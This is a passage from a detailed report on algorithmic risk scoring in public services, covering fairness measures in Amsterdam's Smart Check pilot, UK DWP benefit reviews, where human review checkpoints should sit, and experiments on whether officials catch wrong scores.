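With an EBM, staff can check each curve and ask who has the values that raise the score. If the curve for address changes jumps to 0.4 for people who moved recently, staff would think of refugees leaving a reception centre and women leaving a violent partner. A ranking of inputs by average contribution is a poor substitute, because an input that matters for only a few people ranks low even if it decides all their cases.

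Some proxies are combinations of inputs, which no single curve reveals. An expert on recruitment software described a test for these in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The expert removes the obvious clues to candidates' gender, then tries to predict it from the remaining data. If the prediction succeeds, the data still contain proxies. The recommender may not use them, so the next step is to examine its scores.

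The test needs a record of each person's gender or origin, which organisations often don't have or may not be allowed to collect. One company told FRA that this creates a paradox, because it needs sensitive data to prove that it is not discriminating. Another uses nationality to test for ethnic bias, but admits this is not a very good substitute. An employer deleted home addresses because they can indicate social class, but kept the distance to the workplace, which may still reveal some of the same information.

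### Comparing errors between groups

Higher scores for one group don't show that the model treats that group wrongly. In Rotterdam, the reporters could show that women scored higher than men, but they had no data on whether investigators found more fraud among women. To check this, an office needs past cases in which it knows both whether the model flagged the person and what a proper investigation found.

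Even then the answer depends on what the office counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
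| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate because flags on them were more often mistaken. Both results are correct. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate had a 44% chance of being flagged, even though two-thirds of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were right.

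This is possible because the groups differ in how many applications warranted investigation. The table implies about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Calling this share p, and the share of those applications that the model catches the detection rate, the measures are tied together:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate) × detection rate

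If p differs between two groups, a model with the same false discovery rate and the same detection rate for both must have different false positive rates, unless it produces no false positives. Making a model more accurate could still narrow several gaps at once, though it generally could not close them all. The formula therefore doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

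The value of p may also be wrong. Investigators decided which applications warranted investigation, and if they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, p would be too high for that group and some wrong flags would count as correct. The false discovery rate would then make the model look more accurate than it is for the group it mistreats. It also helps to mix a random sample of unflagged applications with the flagged ones sent to investigators, without telling them which are which. Otherwise the office never learns which applications the model should have flagged but didn't, and investigators know that every file they receive was flagged.

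### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Until then, a caseworker had read each welfare application and sent the doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to a city adviser interviewed for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

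The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applicants with a score above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

An earlier version of the model used age. In late 2021 the team presented the model and its variables to the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It said that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that profiling everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the team removed age and cut the number of inputs. But the objection to profiling everyone was about the model's purpose, so no change to the inputs could have resolved it.

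The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with, so the training data overrepresented suspicious cases. The city also admitted that the labels left room for subjective judgement, which means some may have reflected prejudice.

### The first test and the correction

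The city then tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This pre-pilot gave the city new judgements on recent cases before the model could harm anyone.

The city had chosen the false positive share as its measure of fairness because it held that needless investigations should burden all groups equally. The model did badly by this measure, wrongly flagging people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center story, men were also 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also measured its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse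 of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. A common way to do this is to give both groups the same weighted share of cases worth investigating. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found 40 of the first group and 60 of the second worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, there would be 50 in each group. The team would therefore multiply the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by about 0.83, and adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. The model would then be less likely to link inputs associated with a non-Western nationality to cases worth investigating. This method assumes that the model should not learn from the difference in investigators' findings, which is reasonable if the difference reflects prejudice but reduces accuracy if it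 doesn't.

On the old applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared even worse by comparison. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that evening out results for migrants as a whole could leave some of them, such as migrant women, worse off.

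### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's accounts give April as the start. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations than before, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

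Part of this probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, since more than half of the cases the model learned from deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part. For example, if a pilot of this size wrongly flagged 40 of 800 men and 49 of 800 women (made-up numbers), women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often. But two groups with identical risks would differ by nine or more wrong flags about a third of the time.

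The city's later, milder summary on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The performance claim is hard to reconcile with the journalists' figures, which come from tests the city ran for them on its own data. The two accounts may measure false positives differently, since the number of wrong flags can rise while their share of all flags falls.

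It is also unclear what the reviewing officials saw. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public description of Smart Check, the city explained that the model labelled each application "research-worthy" or not and made transparent which data had led to the label. An enforcement officer then checked whether the application needed investigation, a second one investigated it, and an income official made the decision. Staff had training and written instructions against trusting the model too much. Although an EBM makes an exact explanation available for every flag, the entry doesn't describe the screen, so officers may have seen all 15 contributions, only the score, or just the label.

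In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Project staff had wanted about another year of testing, but they could not rule out that the model discriminated, and he later told the council that he would have found such a pilot very hard to justify. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at around €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision."

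### What reading the model could not reveal

Because Smart Check was readable, people without technical training could object to the use of age before the model scored anyone. Journalists could make up an applicant and see how each detail changed the score. Learning the same thing about a model like Rotterdam's required hundreds of separate experiments.

But the 15 curves could not have shown that wrong flags would fall almost twice as often on people with a non-Western nationality. To discover that, the city needed the results of new investigations and the applicants' nationality, which the model did not use. In the pilot in the summer of 2023, the reweighted model had the same curves as in the earlier successful test, but its errors fell on different people. The applicants or the investigators' judgements may have changed, or the earlier result may have been partly luck, and reading the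 model more closely would not have revealed any of these.

This limits how far a public body can rely on Rudin's argument. A readable model avoids the errors that come from explaining a model badly, but it still inherits any faults in the labels. An office that chose an EBM but skipped the pre-pilot would have used Amsterdam's first version on live applicants.

### How organisations assess these risks

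Few organisations do as much checking as Amsterdam did. FRA's December 2025 report drew on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the suppliers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk. In public benefits, five of eight respondents raised possible bias unprompted, but nobody mentioned the right to social security, which is at stake when an office wrongly refuses a claim.

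The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's duties on such assessments applied, and the sample is too small to show how common the failings are. In one case, a user of software that predicts prisoners' behaviour reported that two audits had found no bias related to the variables in the system, but an expert told FRA that the same software seemed to systematically give Roma prisoners higher risk scores. If both are right, the audits may have examined the listed variables but missed that some were proxies for ethnicity. In another case, an employer measured bias by age and gender but introduced no new process or policy as a result.

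Simple models may escape assessment under the AI Act. Some interviewees were unsure whether the Act covers techniques such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as an EBM does. FRA wants regulators to interpret the definition broadly because simple systems can discriminate too. If agencies followed Rudin's advice and regulators read the definition narrowly, nobody would have a duty under the Act to assess the models that are easiest to inspect.

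FRA asked organisations how they reduced the risks they had identified, and many relied heavily on human oversight. In most cases it was unclear why they had chosen each measure or whether anyone had tested it. One measure they listed was telling staff clearly that they had final responsibility, which would not have uncovered a proxy or corrected a threshold that was too low.

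## Deciding which cases a person must review

An organisation that relies on human oversight has to decide which cases a person will review. Even a perfect reviewer can correct errors only in the cases they see.

Suppose the housing-benefit office receives 10,000 applications in a year, and 700 of them contain an error that would make the payment wrong. The recommender flags 1,000 applications, of which 400 contain such an error and 600 do not. The other 300 applications with errors are among the 9,000 that it passes.

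### What each checkpoint reaches

If officials review every flag, they open only a tenth of the files and can clear up to 600 wrongly suspected applicants before the office withholds any money. But they never open the files that contain the 300 missed errors. The share of errors that the office catches is the share that reaches a person multiplied by the share that the person recognises. Here 400 of the 700 errors, or 57%, reach a person. If officials recognise 80% of those, the office catches 46% of all errors. Better training could raise that figure to at most 57%.

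Offices still have good reason to review flagged cases first, because a wrong flag can directly harm an honest person. At Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), a model flags high-risk requests for advances and an employee reviews them. Advances are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. A minister said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, that the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests.

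Neither figure shows how much fraud the model misses. The department estimates that fraud in advances for 2024–25 was between zero and £60 million. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising the department's letter to MPs, links this wide range to the lack of a formal programme of random checks.

The housing-benefit office could fill that gap by reviewing a random 500 of its 9,000 unflagged applications. If 300 of the 9,000 contain errors, the sample should include about 17 of them (500 × 300 / 9,000 = 16.7). The office doesn't know the true total, but it can estimate it from the sample. Finding 17 errors in 500 files gives a rate of 3.4%, and 3.4% of 9,000 is 306. Another random sample could have contained 10 errors or 25, so the office should report a range, here roughly 190 to 480 missed errors at 95% confidence. A sample four times as large would make that range about half as wide.

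The sample is a poor way to catch errors, because officials read 29 files for each error they find, compared with two or three when they review flags. It is still useful because every unflagged application has the same chance of selection, so the result applies to all of them.

DWP does something similar across the benefits system. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department samples claims from five or six benefits each year, reuses earlier error rates for others, and uses the rate of a similar benefit for those it has never measured. In 2025–26 it estimated that 8.5% of Universal Credit spending was overpaid. Such estimates depend on how reviewers classify what they find. The auditors have objected since 2018–19 that DWP blames some claimants for misreporting income from other benefits even though its own records show that income. A recommender trained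 on those labels could flag people for review because of the department's oversights.

Officials could also concentrate on borderline cases. Suppose 350 of the 500 flags just above the threshold are wrong, and the 500 applications just below it contain 60 missed errors. Reviewing these 1,000 files could catch all 410 mistakes, far more than the random sample would. However, the 500 highest-scoring flags would then take effect without review, and 250 of those are wrong. A high score is a bad reason to skip review, because a typing error can push an honest applicant's score to the very top.

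The office also cannot estimate the total number of missed errors by scaling up the 60 errors. Applications just below the threshold are more likely to contain errors than those far below it, so applying their error rate to all 9,000 would give 1,080 missed errors instead of 300. A badly placed threshold, like Amsterdam's, also puts the borderline band in the wrong place.

| Checkpoint | Files reviewed | Wrong flags that officials could clear | Missed errors that officials could find |
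|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 10,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Every flag | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| 500 files on each side of the threshold | 1,000 | 350 | 60 |
| Random sample of unflagged files | 500 | 0 | about 17 |

Reviewing every application gives reviewers a chance to catch every error, but it takes ten times as much staff time as reviewing only the flagged ones. Without more staff, each file gets a tenth of the time, and the review may become a formality. Full review makes most sense when cases are few and the stakes are very high, as in decisions to remove a child from home. With enough staff for 1,500 reviews, the housing-benefit office should probably review every flagged application and the random sample. If the sample turned up many errors, the office should correct the recommender or lower the threshold rather than enlarge the sample, which would only measure the problem more precisely.

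### Unfamiliar and uncertain cases

A recommender will score an application even if it has never processed a similar one. If the government creates a new residence permit, a model trained on last year's files will still give the permit's first holders a score, perhaps an extreme one. Software can detect unfamiliar applications by looking for values outside the range in the training data, or by measuring how far an application is from the most similar past cases. A checkpoint for unfamiliar cases catches changes in the law, new groups of applicants and some typing errors. It misses ordinary-looking applications that are wrong, including those a fraudster has copied from a typical file.

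Treating unfamiliar cases as suspicious can also be unfair. Refugees and people with unusual family arrangements will often differ from the cases in the model's training data, so an office that did this would investigate them more than anyone else. The official should instead be told that the score is unreliable, and decide the application without it.

A score can be uncertain even when it is far from the threshold. Two applicants may each have a 30% probability of error, one because 600 of 2,000 similar past applications contained errors and the other because three of ten did. A few more records could easily change the second score. To find unstable scores, an office can train several models on different sets of past cases and compare their results.

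Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models for a selective American university using the same method and inputs. They trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate at predicting admission, but their scores on a scale from 1 to 10 differed for 73.2% of 19,545 applicants. The scores differed most in the middle of the scale.

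A benefit office that sent every such difference between models to a person would therefore review most of its caseload. It would do better to count only disagreements where one model flags the application and the other does not. Agreement between models is also weak reassurance if both were trained on data from the same prejudiced investigations.

The university then ran a field experiment during its 2022 admissions cycle. For each applicant, it randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it. The experiment tested whether an arbitrary difference in the score changed their decisions. Because the officers saw no range or warning, it did not test the effect of telling experts about uncertainty.

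Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and the effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. But the data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 points. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, an increase that large would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, which applicants would care about.

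It is also unclear how much the officers used the scores. Lee and colleagues call the scores consequential because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. But the models were trained to predict the university's past decisions, so the scores would correlate with admissions even if every officer ignored them. A direct test of whether showing uncertainty changes decisions would give some officers a single score and others a range such as "4 to 7", then compare their decisions.

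The officers had essays and recommendation letters that the models did not receive, and no score removed an applicant from consideration. This may explain why the choice of model mattered so little. An unstable score is more dangerous when it determines whether anyone reads the file.

### When software sorts before anyone looks

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, 2021) examines procedures that combine automated and human stages. Binns and Veale argue that a procedure with adequate human input overall may still be fully automated for some of the people subject to it. An early automated stage may also rule out results that an official could have chosen later. Someone who looks only at the final step can miss both problems.

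In the housing-benefit office, the first sorting sends 1,000 applications to a human reviewer and leaves 9,000 without one. Most of those 9,000 applicants will be glad, because the office pays them without delay. But suppose the council uses the same arrangement for a hardship fund, with software that shortlists the 1,000 most promising of 10,000 applications. Officials read the shortlist carefully and choose 500 people. The council can truthfully claim that a person made every award, although it refused 9,000 people without anyone reading their applications.

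Binns and Veale wrote before the SCHUFA judgment, when it was still unclear whether European law would treat an early stage as the decision. Most of the hardship fund's refusals would be easy to classify, because no official considers them. Sorting that affects only how closely or how soon an official looks at a case is harder to classify.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses to sort applications from abroad for temporary resident (visitor) visas by risk level and prioritise processing. The department has published the system's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, together with a peer review. The assessment consists largely of fixed questions, many of them yes-or-no, including whether a person is involved. Readers learn little from a "yes" to that question about which applicants get that person's attention,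 or when.

Das and colleagues compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They argue that waiting is a serious consequence, since people can't plan work, travel or family life around an unknown date, and that the impact assessment doesn't adequately account for this. People who post there aren't a representative group, and they can't know whether the software or an ordinary backlog delayed them, but the argument doesn't depend on how common such delays are. If software sets the order of the queue, it can harm someone by making them wait, even if an official later approves their application.

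The department also uses Chinook, a separate tool based on Microsoft Excel that condenses visa files into simplified views. Immigration lawyers and advocates have complained that some officers rely on these summaries instead of reading the full application, and that refusals sound generic. The department says Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Even so, an officer using both tools could have full authority over a case but see it only if one tool selects it, and see only the details the other displays. Officers should receive the complete file at this checkpoint. The department should also have officers fully read a random selection of applications from every risk level, without showing them the level.

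### The live test in Universal Credit

Since 2022, DWP has been checking existing Universal Credit claims under a programme called Targeted Case Review. Staff ask claimants for evidence of their circumstances and decide whether the payments are correct. According to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the British anti-poverty charity CPAG, the programme started with lower-risk claims that had begun during the pandemic and were still being paid.

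In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to select these cases (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports, however, that automation helps to select people for review. Both statements could be true, because a rule that selects every claim opened in a certain month would be automated but would not score anyone's risk.

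In 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help select Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that only 21% of reviews find payment errors. By that figure, nearly four in five of the people reviewed go through an intrusive process even though their claim is correct.

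Without disputing the 21% figure, the department replied that its staff will always make the decisions on selected cases, that it supports vulnerable claimants during reviews, and that the programme has saved £1.7 billion. Its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

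The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the same figure. It records 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600 found an incorrect claim, including claims that paid too little. The share of reviews finding an incorrect claim fell from 32% in 2022–23 to 20% in 2024–25, while the number of reviews a year rose from about 24,000 to 924,000. One would expect this fall if staff checked the most doubtful claims first, but less experienced reviewers or a real fall in errors could also have contributed.

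Almost all of these reviews predate the reported test, so the 21% describes the selection that the new model is supposed to improve, not the model itself. It also can't be compared directly with the 8.5% of Universal Credit spending that was overpaid in 2025–26, because it is a share of claims, not of money.

By the department's estimates, the reviews save more than they cost, even though only 21% of them find an incorrect claim. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the programme's dedicated funding at £447 million over the three years to March 2025, or about £390 per review and £1,800 per incorrect claim. DWP estimates savings of £581 million in the same period, or £1,168 million including later payments that the reviews prevented.

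Those sums exclude the burden of reviews on claimants whose payments were correct. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence put him under serious "psychological strain", made worse by the lack of explanation. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect it to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

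Binns and Veale's argument applies directly to the department's assurance that staff make the decisions. Staff decide whether to change a payment, but the model would help determine who has to prove that a payment is right. Even when an employee correctly closes a review with no change, the claimant has already had weeks of worry. A check on the selection itself would have to come before the department writes to the claimant. An official could look at the records the department already holds and drop the review if those records resolve the question.

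People whom the model doesn't select may also lose out. According to the National Audit Office, officials' mistakes led to underpayments of £1.2 billion across all DWP benefits in 2025–26, and claimants missed out on a further £3.7 billion through their own errors. A model trained only to find overpayments would direct reviewers away from these people. The live test could detect this if staff also reviewed a random set of claims and counted both overpayments and underpayments. Comparing the random claims with those the model selected would also show whether the model finds more errors than chance, and whether it burdens some groups with more fruitless reviews than others.

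### Ranked lists and what they leave out

Some systems recommend a few options from a much larger set, without accusing anyone or refusing anything. Suppose an adviser at an employment office is helping a warehouse worker with a back injury, and the software searches 4,000 vacancies and displays ten. The adviser can see that the third is too far away and the seventh involves heavy lifting, but not that a suitable dispatcher's job ranked fortieth because its title didn't resemble anything on the worker's CV. She may reject several suggestions and feel that she has reviewed the list thoroughly, and the worker has no refusal to appeal against.

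The software can exclude a vacancy at several stages. It may first remove jobs that are too far away or require a driving licence, then score the remainder, and finally reorder the results to avoid sending every jobseeker to the same employer. Feature attributions for the ten displayed jobs explain only those jobs' scores. To find omissions, the adviser needs to know how many vacancies each filter removed and what would have brought others onto the list. She can act at once on a counterfactual explanation such as "A limit of 40 km instead of 30 would have added these three jobs." A global explanation could reveal that the software rarely shows technical jobs to women with the same qualifications as men, which no single list would show.

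Refugee placement adds competition between the people on the list. GeoMatch, a tool from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, uses records of earlier arrivals to predict how likely refugees are to find work in each possible location. It then recommends placements that fit the available capacity, and a placement officer makes the decision. An invented case with two families and one place in each of two towns shows what the officer could miss:

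| | Chance of work in Northtown | Chance of work in Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 60% | 55% |
| Family B | 50% | 20% |

Both families have a better chance of employment in Northtown, but only one can go there. Their chances add up to 80 points if Family A goes and 105 if Family B goes, so software that maximises total employment recommends Southtown for Family A.

An attribution might explain Family A's 55% by the parents' ages, languages and work experience. That could be accurate and still not explain the recommendation, which depends on Family B. The officer needs to see the family's predicted chances in every town and know that capacity ruled out the town with the best chance. She can then weigh facts missing from the records, such as a sister in Northtown. She has to do this before the towns confirm their places, because moving Family A afterwards would displace someone else.

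In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analyse mathematically what happens when an agency serves people in rank order until its resources run out. Everyone above the cut-off receives help, people in the group at the cut-off share what is left, and everyone below has no chance. They show that relative differences between groups can grow without limit as resources become scarcer.

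Suppose an employment office ranks 1,000 jobseekers for a training course, half of them under 50 and half older. The top 500 include 350 younger people and 150 older ones, while the top 200 include 180 and 20. With 500 places, 70% of younger and 30% of older jobseekers get on the course. If a budget cut reduces this to 200 places, the shares fall to 36% and 4%. An office that monitored only the gap in percentage points would report an improvement, from 40 points to 32, even though a younger person is now nine times as likely as an older one to get a place, up from a little over twice as likely.

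Moon and Guha also consider reserving a share of the places for each category. Reserving half for each age group would give everyone in this example a 20% chance, but some younger people would lose places to older people who rank lower. Their model is deliberately simple and doesn't establish which rule is fairer. It does mean that someone should review the cut-off whenever the number of places changes, even if the recommender hasn't changed.

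The number of places also affects whether officials can depart from a ranking. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a limited supply. A caseworker with one override left and two cases to go should use it on the first case only if the benefit exceeds what she can expect from the second. If the second case has an even chance of offering no benefit or an average benefit of 10, its expected benefit is 5, so she should use the override on the first case only if the benefit is more than 5.

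Pokharel and colleagues used past decisions by homelessness services in St. Louis to reconstruct the usual rule for assigning housing. They found that caseworkers departed from this rule in favour of a type of housing more often when people had recently moved out of it. Departures also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could account for that. The caseworkers were not overriding software recommendations, but vacancies could plausibly affect those overrides too, because a caseworker who disagrees with a ranking can do little about it once every place is taken.

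For ranked lists, a reviewer should do one check before the cut-off takes effect, with the filters and some of the omitted options visible. To find out what its lists usually omit, the employment office could also have advisers search for vacancies themselves in a random sample of cases before they see the software's ten suggestions. A second adviser could then compare the two lists without knowing which came from the software. Suitable jobs that appear only on the first adviser's list would be direct evidence of what the software had left out.

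## What reviewing officials catch and what they miss

Human review helps only if the official can tell a wrong recommendation from a correct one. This ability can be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that officials reject, and the wrongful override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. In the housing-benefit office, 600 of the 1,000 flags are wrong. If officials reject 480 of those and 40 of the 400 correct flags, their catch rate is 80% and their wrongful override rate is 10%. Officials who decided every flag by coin toss would still override about 500 a year, but both of their rates would be about 50%.

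Few studies measure both rates, because this requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Most measure something easier to observe, such as whether people follow a score that other evidence contradicts, or whether outcomes improve once staff can see a score. The results seem to conflict partly because the studies measure different things.

### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments from the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a table with a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 for her future performance, supposedly 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst assessment. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced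 the scores, and the others read that consultants had.

Few participants followed the score by dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher. Among 605 members of the public, 11.5% did so when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In a second sample of 904, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. The 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the third experiment were less willing to follow an algorithm than consultants, at 4.8% and 8.6%.

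This is good evidence that people don't defer to a score merely because software produced it. We can infer less from it about automation bias in daily work, because the contradictory evidence was in the same small table as the score, and participants made one decision with no previous experience of the system. A caseworker who has just seen 200 correct flags in a row may read the next file differently, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that experience with a reliable system could increase deference. The design also couldn't show whether people overlook problems that a system fails to flag.

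The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence by giving the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or "El Amrani", a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among participants of Dutch descent, members of the public followed the low score in 12.3% of cases when the teacher was named El Amrani and in 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch name. For the civil servants, the figures were 5.0% for El Amrani and 8.3% for a teacher with a Dutch name.

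The result for the public is weaker than it looks. It is significant at the usual threshold only when testing for a difference in the expected direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 for a difference in either direction). Most of the gap came from people who had the consultants' score. Among those who had the algorithm's score, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, but the sample was too small to establish that the source of the advice made a difference.

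The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that included nationality as an input to select applicants for scrutiny. Its staff had checked the flagged applications by hand and then wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case unprompted when asked for an example of government algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, at least for a time. But the officials may also have given the answer they thought proper, since the survey came from a panel with links to the government.

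### Choosing whom to hire or lend to

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with repeated choices and real money. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. None took part as a public official, and they had no legal duty to give applicants reasons or hear their objections.

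Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided unaided. A second had a "fair" recommender, which did not use gender or nationality, and a third had one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which recommender they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

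The professionals followed both recommenders equally, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant had a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, though the recommenders had learned from the same pool of 528 applicants and might have done worse with new ones.

The recommenders had only a weak influence, but they changed who was chosen. Professionals working without one favoured women. The fair recommender removed that preference, and the discriminatory one reversed it and also put Italians at a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that women were chosen in 53 of every 100 pairs of a man and a woman without software, and in 47 with the discriminatory recommender. Only six choices in a hundred would have changed, and a supervisor watching one person make 12 choices would have noticed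 nothing. Low adherence to a biased recommender is therefore poor evidence that it is harmless.

Participants' own preferences mattered just as much with a recommender as without one. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That follows for reviewers in the participants' position, but they were unusually poorly placed to correct the discriminatory recommender, because it used exactly the six details they could see and they knew nothing else about the applicants.

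### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a good deal of information that the county's risk-scoring software doesn't. They read or hear what the caller reports, can search the family's records, and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have also had a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will later remove the child from home or receive another report. During the period researchers studied, cases with a removal score of 18 or more carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

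The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores. It disclosed the fault, giving De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) a rare chance to study errors that would be unethical to create on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports of possible abuse or neglect from before and after the launch.

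Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited. Staff had apparently picked up signs of real need.

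The officials were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake, so they rejected somewhat under 34% of the correct labels and 43% of the wrong ones. These are the closest figures in this evidence to a wrongful override rate and a catch rate. Inflated scores below the top of the scale made little difference to their decisions. The fault was therefore more likely to lead to a needless investigation than to leave a child at risk without one.

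These findings have limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a "right" score here is only the one the model would have produced with correct inputs, which could still be wrong about the family. Some recalculated scores also differed because records had changed after the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the database fault. But if an investigation led to the change, the new score could make the staff look more perceptive than they were.

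### What staff did to racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues used the same county's records to ask how staff changed racial disparities. Their 2022 paper compared the decisions of staff who had the score with those the software would have made alone. The county then told them that they had used the wrong data, in which some children shared an identification number, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, published both sets of results:

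| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone: Black / white children investigated | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Staff with the score: Black / white children investigated | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Staff before the score existed: Black / white children investigated | 52.5% / 41.2% | 50.5% / 42.7% |
| Accurate decisions, software alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
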